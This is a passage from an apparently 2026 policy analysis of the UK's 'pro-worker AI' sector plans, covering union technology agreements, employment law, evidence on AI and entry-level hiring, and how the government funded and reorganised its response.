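| Improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A finger clip that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Unclear |
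| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Yes |

Plain augmentation is in the "unclear" group because faster workers are not always better off. Suppose 20 electricians complete 100 jobs a month and a new tool makes each of them 25% faster. If orders stay at 100, their employer needs only 16 electricians. If lower prices raise orders to 125, all 20 keep their jobs, and if orders rise further, the employer has to hire more.

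The economists also imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives such detailed instructions that an untrained person could do the repair, so airlines would no longer pay for a mechanic's training. Another helps qualified mechanics diagnose difficult faults, which raises the value of their knowledge but lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with hardly any existing workers to undercut. Only the spacecraft tool is unambiguously pro-worker, and the economists admit that such cases are rare.

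New tasks have created many jobs in the past. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers worked in job specialities that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation mostly removed factory and office jobs. The people who lost work were often not qualified for the new jobs.

There is less evidence on AI itself. Engineers at Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, reportedly halved the time they spend writing maintenance reports, but there are no data on their wages. A better example is a Chinese delivery platform that added a voice chatbot so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others, and the chatbot closed the gap.

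#### Is the definition any use?

Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, argues that the definition contradicts itself. Technology that expands workers' abilities usually makes those abilities less scarce, and therefore less valuable. He points out that teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of people who already could, but nobody thinks schools are bad for workers. He would judge a technology by its effect on all workers' incomes, and doubts that anyone can predict that effect well enough to choose which technologies to promote.

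The criticism is fair when applied to predictions. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and an Amazon app that directs and monitors delivery drivers, and they guess that the two use much the same technology. They consider the assistant potentially pro-worker because its designers want to support workers' independence, but admit that an employer could turn it into a monitoring tool. A government that wants pro-worker AI may therefore do better to set rules for how employers use AI than to pick good products.

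The economists' explanation of why firms neglect pro-worker AI is more useful than their definition of it. Workers whose knowledge is essential can bargain for higher pay, so managers may automate their tasks to weaken that bargaining position, even if the firm becomes slightly less productive. If this is common, employers will not always choose the AI that is best for the economy or for their staff.

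They are also confident that AI will often work better as an adviser than as a replacement, because an adviser can be useful despite making mistakes. AI has become more reliable since they wrote that in February, so it could probably now take over a wider range of work entirely.

### What each plan offers workers

The Champions mostly use "pro-worker" in a looser sense that includes training, better jobs and a say for staff. Their offers leave employers a good deal of freedom.

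| Plan | Main offer to workers | What employers could still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Training for operators, engineers and managers; safety testing; effects on the workforce count when deciding whether to expand the programme | Whether to use higher productivity to expand output or cut jobs |
| Clean energy | Recognition that the sector lacks skills | Almost everything, since the plan is an interim one |
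| Creative industries | An "augmentation-first" statement and a role for unions in designing training | Whether to sign, and whether to keep to it |
| Digital and technologies | Redesigned junior jobs | How many young people to hire |
| Life sciences | Agreements with unions, redeployment and human final decisions | Whether to sign an agreement |
| Professional and business services | Tools that let small firms test how AI would affect staffing | Whether to retrain staff or cut jobs |
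| Financial services | Employer commitments to AI training and a possible skills plan for the sector | Whether to make the commitment, and how many staff to keep |

Training helps workers most when it leads to work that needs new expertise, such as supervising a laboratory robot. A course in using a chatbot may only make someone faster at the same job, which the economists would count as unclear.

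The two services plans offer workers the least protection, although AI could speed up much of the work in both sectors. Sayed worries about firms that stop investing in staff and expect AI to shrink their workforce, but none of her four priorities addresses this directly. Rees and Dhawan treat workers mainly as people who need skills.

### The guarantees in the life sciences plan

Hallett goes furthest in acknowledging job losses, writing that "we cannot and should not say" that AI will take no jobs. He names the work he expects to disappear: comparing large spreadsheets of trial data by hand, logging routine laboratory samples and drafting standard compliance forms. This list is more helpful to a laboratory worker than a general promise that AI will change jobs.

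But a few lines later he says that AI "is not replacing our workforce", because the sector needs over 100,000 new and replacement workers. Both statements can be true of the sector as a whole, but someone who logs samples would need training, time and an employer willing to wait before they could help fill a shortage of computational biologists. Hallett also cites experts who believe AI will not replace experienced drug discovery scientists, which leaves open what will happen to inexperienced ones.

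#### Workplace technology agreements

Hallett would encourage every life sciences employer to sign a formal agreement with its unions before using AI on a large scale. He calls this the more radical part of his proposal, and suggests three terms:

- Early consultation. Unions would join the discussion while the employer is still piloting a tool, before it has bought the tool and introduced it everywhere.
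- Algorithmic transparency. The employer would disclose what data the AI uses and how it monitors work, and make sure that it complies with data protection and human rights standards.
- Redeployment over redundancy. If AI reduced the time an employee spent on a task, the employer would have to give that time to more valuable research, patient care or training.

Early consultation is probably the cheapest of these for an employer and could prevent expensive mistakes. The people who log samples know which labels are often wrong, and a manager who asks them during the pilot can still change the software or buy a different product.

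Redeployment is the most valuable promise for workers. If ten laboratory technicians each spend two days a week on data entry and AI cuts this to half a day, the laboratory saves 15 days of work a week, equal to three full-time jobs. Under a redeployment agreement, all ten would keep their jobs and spend a day and a half a week on other work, whereas without one the laboratory could make three of them redundant.

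The laboratory could still save the money, but more slowly. If three technicians left over the next few years, Hallett's terms would not require it to replace them. Redeployment protects people who already have jobs, but some school leavers and graduates could miss out on jobs that are not refilled.

#### A human makes the final decision

Hallett separately proposes a national "Human-in-the-Loop" framework for the sector, under which a person would remain responsible for choosing a drug candidate, dealing with a quality problem in manufacturing or judging a worker's performance. He also supports frameworks like those of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British unions, to prevent employers from dismissing or disciplining anyone solely because of an algorithm nobody can explain.

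His statement that the "execution" of decisions will always rest with a human is too broad, because elsewhere in the plan he praises automated laboratories in Liverpool that run hundreds of experiments without human intervention. Presumably he wants people to make the decisions that matter and machines to run the experiments. The framework would have to define that boundary.

A human decision also means little if the person has no time to make it. A manager who spends four hours approving 200 AI performance ratings has 72 seconds for each one. For the review to be meaningful, the employer would have to give the manager the evidence behind each rating, enough time to read it and the authority to disagree, but Hallett includes none of these conditions.

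### Should the promises be law?

Hallett would only encourage employers to sign, so the firms that treat workers worst could decline. Unions want legal rights, while ministers and employers' groups prefer partnership. The disagreement is partly about how much existing law covers.

#### What the law already requires

An employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days must consult their union or elected representatives, whether or not AI is the reason. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. The duty begins when the employer is already proposing redundancies, much later than the pilot stage Hallett has in mind. A laboratory that cuts 15 jobs falls below the threshold.

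Staff can be consulted earlier under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, which cover decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. The regulations apply only to organisations with at least 50 employees, and usually at least 2% of employees (with a minimum of 15 people) must first request an arrangement. Employers must also consult staff about the health and safety effects of new technology, which could matter if software sets the pace of work.

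The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened restrictions on automated decisions. An employer can now let software make many important decisions about workers on its own. The employer must tell the worker, allow them to contest the decision, and provide a human review on request. Stricter limits apply when the software uses sensitive information such as health records. These safeguards cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so there could be a legal dispute over whether they apply when the manager has 72 seconds per rating.

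Hallett's framework goes further because a person would make the initial decision, without the worker having to ask. Employees who have worked for long enough can also claim unfair dismissal, but only after they have lost the job.

A formal agreement with a union might add less than it appears to. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and contains a provision making it binding. Some terms, such as a right to redeployment, can bind the employer if they become part of each worker's contract. Hallett does not say whether he wants agreements of this kind. He notes that smaller firms account for most of the sector's sites, and many of them probably have no union to sign with.

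#### The unions' case

The TUC called the government's June announcements "tentative first steps", according to Morning Star's *Labour's AI support package lacks 'concrete action,' unions say*. Unions also asked for a "digital dividend", meaning that workers should share in the gains from AI.

In April 2024 the TUC published a draft law setting out the legal rights it wanted for workers. The draft, which never became law, would have required employers to assess the risks and consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions about them, such as hiring or dismissal. It would also have let workers demand an explanation of such a decision and have a person reconsider it.

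In Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel*, Mike Clancy, general secretary of the union Prospect, argues that workers can benefit only if they have "a real voice in the process". He also argues that cutting graduate jobs now could leave employers short of experienced staff later.

#### The case for voluntary partnership

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), an employers' organisation, also wants firms to involve their staff. In the CBI's *AI Skills Report*, member companies say morale and adoption are highest when employees help choose which parts of their jobs AI should support. The CBI says few participating members see large-scale redundancies, and most are changing roles gradually and retraining people. It lists twelve priorities, all on training, education and coordination, and none is a new employment right.

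The strongest argument for a voluntary approach is flexibility. A law written for today's tools could soon be out of date, and a duty to consult on every use of AI would cover even minor uses, such as software that takes notes in meetings. Extra obligations may also discourage hiring. The *Young People and Work Report* (2026) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says that uncertainty around the Employment Rights Bill has already affected recruitment for early-career jobs.

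Liz Kendall took a similar position when she was technology secretary. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026), she admitted that "some jobs are at risk" and said that workers should have a say in how their employers introduce AI. She argued that people who fear for their jobs will resist the technology, so firms have their own reasons to consult them. She said employers "should" have these conversations but announced no new duty to do so.

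Partnership probably works well for the companies in the CBI's group, which include AstraZeneca and Lloyds, but they chose to take part, and the CBI says their views do not represent the whole economy. An employer that wants to use AI to weaken its workers' bargaining position has no reason to sign Hallett's agreement.

A narrower law could deal with this without regulating every chatbot. It would require consultation and a proper human decision when AI affects hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal, and leave other uses to voluntary agreements. The TUC's focus on high-risk decisions is consistent with this approach. Redeployment is harder to require by law, because some firms have no other work to offer.

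### The Early Careers Jobs Alliance

These protections do little for people still looking for their first job. Gallagher therefore proposed an alliance of employers, unions, trade bodies and young people to work out what junior jobs should look like once AI does some of the work. She wants firms to "redesign, not retreat from" early-career opportunities.

Gallagher wanted industry to lead the initiative. It would ask employers to review how AI is changing junior work, protect time for structured learning, and pilot new entry-level roles, apprenticeships or graduate schemes. It would also produce job descriptions and skills frameworks that other firms could reuse.

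The government announced the Early Careers Jobs Alliance two days before it published her plan. Gallagher and Clancy co-chair the Alliance, which has £20 million of public money, according to the UK Government's *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*. It starts with digital and technology firms and should later cover all eight Industrial Strategy sectors. The announcement does not include a breakdown of the £20 million.

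techUK, which has joined, describes four areas of work. The Alliance will map how AI is changing the tasks in junior jobs, design models for dividing work between people and AI, define what a good entry-level role looks like, and test new job designs in pilots run by employers and unions. It will use evidence from the new AI Economics Institute. techUK sees this as a change of approach, because most earlier policy tried to prepare young people for jobs without asking whether employers would still offer those jobs.

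Employers have a reason to act together on junior hiring. A junior programmer costs money to train and may then leave for a competitor, so each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere. AI makes this worse if it can do the simple tasks that used to cover part of a trainee's cost. Suppose a trainee costs £45,000 a year, including supervision, and used to produce work worth £40,000, so the firm paid a net £5,000 to develop a future engineer. If AI can now do half of that work almost for free, the net cost rises to £25,000, and many firms would stop paying it. A joint commitment could help, but only if enough competitors joined and kept to it. Neither Gallagher nor the government has proposed a target for the number of junior jobs.

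#### Autotrader

Gallagher's main example is Autotrader, the online car marketplace. It runs a two-year graduate programme that teaches basic engineering as well as communication and teamwork, so that new engineers can tell whether an AI tool has produced good code. Its apprentices now spend longer in a classroom, practising difficult tasks before they work on live systems. Students taking T-Levels, technical qualifications for 16- to 19-year-olds, get work experience in project teams.

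In 2026 these trainees made up around 10% of Autotrader's engineering team, its largest group so far. This shows that a company can use AI heavily and still recruit young people. The example would be more informative with the number of trainees in earlier years, the cost of the extra classroom time, and the share who stayed on as permanent engineers. The 10% figure alone can mislead because the trainees' share rises if the company cuts other engineers. For example, 20 trainees are 10% of a team of 200 but 12.5% of a team of 160.

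#### Progress since June

The Alliance promised an initial report in the autumn, pilots by the end of the year and a final report in summer 2027. By early December it did not appear to have published the initial report, and there was no public sign of the pilots. It may have been working with firms privately, but employers deciding on their 2027 graduate intake have nothing from it to use.

### Is AI already taking entry-level jobs?

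More than a million people aged 16 to 24 in Britain are out of work, education and training, and youth unemployment is at its highest for over a decade, according to the CBI's *Opportunity in every postcode* (2026). Many of these young people would have looked for jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants, where firms use AI less, so researchers have to separate AI's effect from that of a generally weak job market.

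#### The 44% fall in young programmers

The most alarming British figure, from a footnote to Gallagher's plan, is a 44% fall in 2024 in the number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming. She rightly calls it suggestive and says there is no conclusive evidence that AI caused it.

The figure comes from a household survey, not payroll records. The UK Government's *Economic Estimates* (2025) gives these results provisional status because the survey had too few respondents. Results from small samples can change a lot by chance. In an invented example, if a survey found 100 young programmers one year and 56 the next, the real fall could plausibly be anything from 22% to 60%. If it found 25 and then 14, the real change could be anything from a fall of about 70% to a small rise. One year's change for a narrow age group therefore deserves little weight.

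The statistics also count jobs by type of business, so "computer programming" probably includes some people who don't write code. The whole digital sector shrank that year, from 1.89 million jobs to 1.77 million, though Gallagher's plan defines the sector differently. The UK Government's *Economic Estimates* describe rapid growth from 2019 to 2022, then a plateau, then this fall, the first in ten years. Firms that hired too many people during the pandemic would have cut back even without AI, and the easiest way to do that is to stop recruiting graduates.

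A 44% fall is large enough to suggest a real change for young people in the industry, but the survey cannot show how much of the fall AI caused.

#### Hiring in Britain in 2026

More recent evidence comes from *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, which the AI & the Future of Work Unit and the professional networking site LinkedIn published with a government research team. In April 2026, hiring across Britain was 14% lower than a year earlier, and entry-level hiring had fallen by about as much as other hiring. It was down in 30 of the 38 entry-level occupations tracked. The steepest falls were for accountants (29%), graphic designers (28%) and software engineers (27%), all jobs in which AI can do part of the work. Sales and customer-facing jobs grew.

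If AI were replacing beginners but not experienced workers, junior hiring should be falling faster than senior hiring. The UK Government's *A snapshot of entry level hiring in the UK* compares the two in four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Entry-level hiring | Senior hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Down 19% | Down 10% |
| Finance | Down by roughly the same rate as senior hiring | Down by roughly the same rate as entry-level hiring |
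| Legal | Down 12% | Down 20% |
| Sales | Down 6% | Down 15% |

Only engineering fits the pattern, and its gap appeared in early 2026. That timing is consistent with recent improvements in AI coding tools, but a few months of data are not enough to establish that the tools caused the gap. Law is a counterexample, because AI can draft and search documents well, yet senior hiring fell more than junior hiring. LinkedIn's figures count hires, so they do not show how many young people left or kept their jobs.

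Employers give conflicting accounts of AI's effect on entry-level jobs. In a May 2026 survey of 1,001 business leaders, 60% of large employers and 24% of small ones said AI or automation had reduced their entry-level roles (Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*). Yet only 46% of the large employers had reduced such roles in the past year. Some may have counted earlier cuts, or roles they replaced with others. The think tank that analysed the survey does not blame AI alone for weak hiring, and Work Foundation's *First steps* describes the effect on employment so far as limited. In Prospects Luminate's *AI early career fears rise* (2026), most employers said AI was not yet a major cause of falling entry-level hiring.

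The Prospects research also found that 13% of students and early-career workers had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year earlier. This complicates studies of young workers, because if students avoid programming because they expect AI to take the jobs, the number of young programmers will fall even at firms that would have hired them.

#### American payroll records

The best employment data are American. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026, and finds no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

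The 19% is a gap between two groups, not necessarily a fall in jobs. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations had stayed the same, their employment in exposed ones would have fallen by 19%. If it had grown by 25% in less exposed occupations, the same gap would mean a rise of about 1% in exposed ones.

Payroll records avoid the small samples that weaken the British figure. They also allow comparisons between workers within the same company. If a bank cuts all its junior hiring by 10% because business is slow, both groups of young workers shrink and the comparison is unaffected. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), made this adjustment and found a relative decline of 16%. The result held when technology firms were left out, so a slump in that sector alone does not explain it. Employers adjusted more by employing fewer young people than by changing pay.

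The earlier version also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. This is some of the best evidence that the difference matters for jobs. It gives Davies's approach some support, though augmentation alone does not meet the economists' definition of pro-worker.

Fortune (2026) reported that critics challenged the findings as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. The gap has since widened steadily to the 19% reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary. A brief shock would probably have faded by now, so the trend makes it more likely that AI has had an effect.

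Studies of this kind do not prove that AI caused the fall in hiring. They combine employment records with a rating of how much AI could do, or already does, in each occupation, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains. The rating does not show whether a particular employer used AI before it stopped hiring. Comparing workers within a company controls for shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not for those that affect AI-exposed jobs more. For example, if high interest rates make a bank postpone new software, it needs fewer young programmers but just as many cashiers. The stable employment of experienced programmers is only partial evidence against this explanation, because firms often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone.

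SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so AI can explain little of the initial decline. It is a more plausible cause of the widening since then.

The evidence makes it likely that AI is reducing some entry-level hiring, especially in software, but that its effect on total employment remains small. Nobody yet knows how many young British people AI has kept out of work. American firms use AI more and can dismiss staff more easily than British firms, so applying the 19% figure to Britain would be a guess.

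Britain's own records could provide a better answer. Tax data show the age, pay and employer of nearly every employee, though not their occupation. Researchers could link these data to firms' answers about AI in the official surveys, then compare how the number of young employees changed at firms after they adopted AI with the change over the same period at similar firms that had not. The comparison would be imperfect because growing firms may be keener to adopt AI, but it would use actual adoption. The Alliance could supply detail missing from the tax records by asking employers in its pilots to report how many juniors they hired, what work the juniors did and how many were still there two years later.

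## The government's response and what has been delivered

The government published the first six plans on 8 June 2026, along with an interim response. It welcomed the plans and promised to consider all of the Champions' ideas, but did not accept or reject them individually. It described problems that several Champions had raised, such as the difficulty of finding good uses for AI, and announced a package of schemes that it expected to "support the delivery of leading proposals". It did not say which proposals it considered leading or give a date for a final response. In July, ministers accepted the recommendations addressed to them in the finance plan.

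### Which recommendations the government took up

Matching the June schemes to the plans shows roughly what the government supported. In the table, "no decision" means ministers either described an idea without committing to it or did not mention it.

| Recommendation | Champion | June response |
|---|---|---|
| An alliance to redesign junior jobs | Gallagher | Funded: £20 million |
| More "Tech Towns" | Gallagher | Funded, but with no separate amount |
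| Public money for trying out AI at work | Dungey and Davies | Partly funded: firms in both sectors can compete for BridgeAI grants |
| A stronger market for AI assurance | Gallagher | Taken up through a new consortium; no amount given |
| Work with regulators on unclear rules | Sayed | Taken up through the advisory AI Growth Lab; no grants for firms |
| A library of AI uses | Gallagher | Welcomed, with help from techUK but no public money mentioned |
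| Lighthouse factories and a skills campaign | Dungey | No decision; described as examples |
| A single "front door" for manufacturers | Dungey | No decision; not mentioned |
| Research access to NHS data in secure systems | Hallett | No decision; described as an example |
| Technology agreements between employers and unions | Hallett | No decision; not mentioned |
| An "augmentation-first" statement | Davies | No decision; not mentioned |
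| Vouchers for expert advice | Davies | No decision; not mentioned |
| A security check and a digital twin for SMEs | Sayed | No decision; not mentioned |
| Running the grid by risk | Yu | No decision; her full review was still to come |

Gallagher did best, unsurprisingly, since she mostly asked the government to extend existing policies and the department responsible for her sector led the June programme. Dungey's national pilot was a much bigger request, and the government did not say whether it would pay for the first phase.

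The most important omission, for a programme that ministers call pro-worker, is a response to Hallett's proposal for agreements with unions. The government argued in the same paper that firms adopt technology faster and more effectively when workers have a say in it, so it should at least have said whether it supported his terms.

### Where the £200 million goes

The government advertised "more than £200 million" of support for AI adoption. Its press release for the summit, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, gives the main breakdown.

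| Item | Amount | First announced in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAI, which matches businesses with British AI suppliers | £100 million | Yes, as an expansion of an existing scheme |
| New initiatives, including more Tech Towns and £4 million for AI scholarships | £53 million | Yes |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £20 million | Yes, but possibly part of the £53 million |
| AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract large data centres | £5 million each | No |

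The first two items add up to £153 million. The government counts the Alliance's £20 million as part of the package, but the press release does not list it separately. The package would reach £203 million with six Growth Zones if the £20 million is additional to the £53 million, or with ten if it is included in the £53 million.

The government had already promised the Growth Zone money. BusinessCloud reported the same £5 million per zone, for business adoption and local skills, as part of a package announced before the November 2025 Budget. So between £153 million and £173 million was first announced in June. Even that may not be extra spending, because the government says it "ringfenced" the package, and a department can ringfence money it already has.

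The June response also mentions £200 million for TechFirst, an existing programme that prepares young people for careers in technology. On the published breakdown, this does not overlap with the £200 million adoption package, since BridgeAI alone takes up about half of that package. Adding the two together to get £400 million for AI adoption would be misleading, because much of TechFirst is training for 400,000 pupils in disadvantaged schools. That training may help employers in several years but will not help a factory install AI now.

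#### What BridgeAI can pay for

BridgeAI is the part of the package closest to what Dungey and Davies wanted. A business and a British AI company apply together for a grant to test an advanced tool in everyday operations. Testing the tool where the business would use it could help with the problem of pilots that never lead to regular use.

The scheme also aims to find customers for British AI companies. The two aims can conflict. If the best tool for a small design studio is American, the studio would presumably have to choose a British one or go without the grant.

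The fund is also small compared with the number of firms that could use it. With grants of £20,000, the most Made Smarter offered, £100 million would support 5,000 projects before running costs. Tests of advanced AI in live operations probably cost more, and at £200,000 each the fund would cover only 500. The scheme could still be worthwhile if other firms learned from the results, so the government should require grant holders to publish what they spent and what they gained.

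#### Computing power and courses

The government responded indirectly to Hallett's request for computing power. On the day of the summit, it announced an AI Hardware Plan worth over £1.1 billion, according to techUK, including £750 million for a new supercomputer. The supercomputer should come online in 2030, too late for a start-up that needs computing time now.

The other large scheme is AI Skills Boost, which offers free online courses to all UK adults and is meant to train 10 million workers by 2030. The government reported that people had taken over 1.7 million courses by April. One person can take several courses, so the number of workers trained may be lower. If the average learner had taken two, the programme would have reached about 850,000 people, less than a tenth of its target.

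### The AI Economics Institute

Simon Johnson, one of the three economists who proposed the strict definition of pro-worker AI, chairs the new AI Economics Institute. The Treasury and DSIT, then the science and technology department, set it up to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth. The institute took over DSIT's Future of Work Unit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a small team of civil servants and outside researchers, modelled on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems.

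The Institute is supposed to find out how firms use AI and what happens to their workers, whereas most current estimates start from the tasks AI could do. Its research plan, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), includes linking company data to official records, building dashboards of adoption by region and sector, and modelling how the economy might adjust. It also covers how firms and workers share the gains, which the economic projections behind the government's case for AI mostly leave out.

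These are the right questions, but the Institute is part of government, does not set policy, and has promised to publish only "selected analysis". It might therefore not publish a finding that a ministerial scheme had failed. The Institute could reduce this risk by announcing its studies before it knows the results, as the researchers in the start-up trial did.

The Institute does not appear to have published any research of its own since June. The closest is the Future of Work Unit's work with LinkedIn on entry-level hiring. Six months is a short time to recruit economists and negotiate access to tax records, so this is not yet a failure. But firms and unions are making decisions about AI now, and early figures with clear caveats would be more useful to them than a polished report in 2028.

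Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, told MPs on 30 November that the Budget had given the Institute an extra £23 million (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026). The Treasury had earlier announced £10 million a year to understand how AI will change jobs and industry. The £23 million may be the same money, in which case it would last a little over two years at that rate.

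#### The data agreement

Employers are to supply part of the Institute's evidence. The UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) lists 37 signatories, including BT, Rolls-Royce, HSBC and the British Chambers of Commerce. They promise to share combined figures on their use of AI, which may cover how they support staff and redesign their work. The agreement is voluntary, and each signatory decides what to provide.

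This makes the data useful for finding examples but unreliable for measuring AI's effects. Suppose ten of the 37 organisations had cut junior jobs because of AI, and six of those ten chose not to share hiring figures. The Institute would see cuts at four organisations out of 31, or 13%, when the true share was 27%. The list is also unrepresentative because it includes several companies that sell AI, such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Accenture, and hardly any small firms, although trade bodies may pass on some of their members' experience.

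The signatories agreed to meet again after six months, around 8 December 2026, to review progress. A simple improvement would be to agree on a few questions that every signatory must answer, including how many people under 25 it employs.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a separate statement with the government. These companies can see how millions of people use their tools, though each sees only its own customers. They promised "close collaboration" and a working group by the end of June. The statement refers to building on data that AI companies have already published, but does not oblige them to share more.

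### The Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize

Johnson also chairs the judges of a prize for organisations whose use of AI benefits their workers. The other judges are Mike Clancy of the union Prospect and Milena Mondini, chief executive of the insurer Admiral. Any organisation with at least five employees in the UK could enter, and workers and unions could nominate an employer, according to ICAEW's *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026). The judges are to shortlist 50 organisations and then choose three winners.

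The entry form included questions about how an employer could show that workers had benefited and what it had done to involve them. But the criteria in the UK government's *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* are looser than Johnson's definition. They include AI that "increases productivity", which he and his co-authors would not count as clearly pro-worker. The judges can correct for this by asking each finalist what happened to pay and staff numbers.

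The government extended the deadline for nominations from 30 September to 7 October. In late November, its page for the prize still listed no shortlist or winners.

The case studies may be the most valuable result. Business school professors will write up the three winners in detail, with teaching notes that universities can use for free, and an American foundation will fund the work. In the trial of 515 start-ups, well-chosen case studies helped founders find more uses for AI. However, there will be only three cases, all of them successes. Asking some of the other 47 finalists what went wrong would also be worthwhile.

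### The change of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, six weeks after the summit, and abolished DSIT. Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business* reported that Liz Kendall, who had commissioned most of the plans' follow-up work, lost her post. Jonathan Reynolds took charge of an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

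Responsibility for AI is now split across several parts of government. AI strategy, the public sector's own use of AI and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet drives the overall strategy. BIST supports science and new industries, and the culture department gained telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service.

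This fact sheet does not assign AI adoption by private firms to any department. In practice, BIST seems to have taken on much of the work, since it now runs the prize and published this year's adoption survey. Kanishka Narayan is the main link between the departments, as Burnham appointed him AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that he would attend cabinet, so AI is better represented at the top of government even though it has lost its own department.

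#### Reactions to the new arrangement

The Institute for Government, a think tank, called DSIT "a department that made sense" because it had brought related policies together. The government justified breaking it up by arguing that technology is the foundation of every industry and should not have a separate department. That argument suits the Champions' plans quite well, since they cover manufacturing, energy and law more than technology companies, but the breakup will work only if the separate departments cooperate.

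Companies also have to find out whom to talk to. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* warned of short-term confusion for technology suppliers, although some hoped a single business department would be easier to deal with. A manufacturer that had spent months discussing a pilot with DSIT officials could face the same confusion.

MPs had similar concerns. On 22 July the chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked the new secretary of state to urgently clarify the department's remit, ministers and budget transfers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026). The government's fact sheet, first published the same day, lists which responsibilities moved but contains no budgets, so MPs could not use it to check whether the money promised in June had moved to the new department with them.

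### The October package

John Healey, the new chancellor, announced his own AI measures on 24 October, four days before the Budget. The total was more than £700 million, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. His priorities were different from those of the June summit, as the amounts in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) show:

- £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab
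- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, of which £25 million is for British AI and cyber security innovators
- £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies
- £10 million a year for understanding how AI will affect jobs and industry.

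The first four items fund security and total £415 million, more than half of the package. The Treasury argues that better protection will give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. This argument has some merit, because many firms do not trust AI products and a serious cyberattack could set adoption back by years. But a national cyber defence centre will not help a small accountancy firm choose a tool or train its staff.

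The investment fund is closer to one of the Champions' ideas, Rees and Dhawan's suggestion that the government support British AI companies. But because the fund invests in AI companies, it helps their customers only indirectly.

On 31 August the Treasury announced a £100 million competition for British AI start-ups to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). This is separate from October's BridgeAI fund, which is also worth £100 million and backs British AI, but is meant to help businesses.

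### Meetings and Jobs Plans

In June, the government made two promises to continue work on the plans. The first was to meet the Champions every quarter for the rest of their terms, to track progress and expand the most promising pilots. Dungey's term was due to end around the start of December, so it could include two meetings at most unless it was extended. Rees's and Dhawan's terms now run until July 2027.

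The government did not commit to publishing minutes of these meetings, so outsiders must judge them by whether a Champion's proposal later gets a budget or a start date. A proposal could get neither even if every meeting took place. The government could publish a short note after each meeting, listing what ministers had agreed to do, at almost no cost.

The second promise was a set of Jobs Plans, in which government, employers and unions would deal with workforce problems in each sector. The June response gives no date for them. They matter to the Early Careers Jobs Alliance in particular, because it is supposed to respond to the problems the plans identify. They could also give Hallett's union agreements a second chance, since unions will help write the plans.

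In November, the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked in Parliament how ministers were monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. Western's reply gives some idea of the new government's priorities. He mentioned the Institute, the AI Taskforce, AI Skills Boost, TechFirst, and new apprenticeships and placements, but not the Alliance, the Jobs Plans or the Champions. Fookes had asked only about monitoring, but since Western also listed training schemes, it is odd that he left out the one body set up specifically to protect entry-level jobs. These omissions do not show that work on any of the three has stopped.

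### What business groups want next

techUK welcomed the June funding and thought it gave the government a credible way to deliver its ambitions, but warned that "delivery is the real test". The government's answer at the time was the promise of quarterly meetings. techUK has also offered to hold ministers to account through its coalition of trade bodies. It is not an entirely independent judge, since it has joined the Alliance, signed the data agreement, leads part of the assurance consortium and is helping Gallagher with her library. If one of these schemes goes badly, techUK would have to criticise its own work.

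The CBI's *The adoption decade*, written with the consultancy Oliver Wyman after the July reorganisation, argues that Britain has enough strategy and now needs coordinated action. The CBI wants a temporary delivery group of government and business, with a named owner for each task and a public measure of progress. It also asks the government to measure how deeply firms use AI and who benefits, which would be a big improvement on counting adopters.

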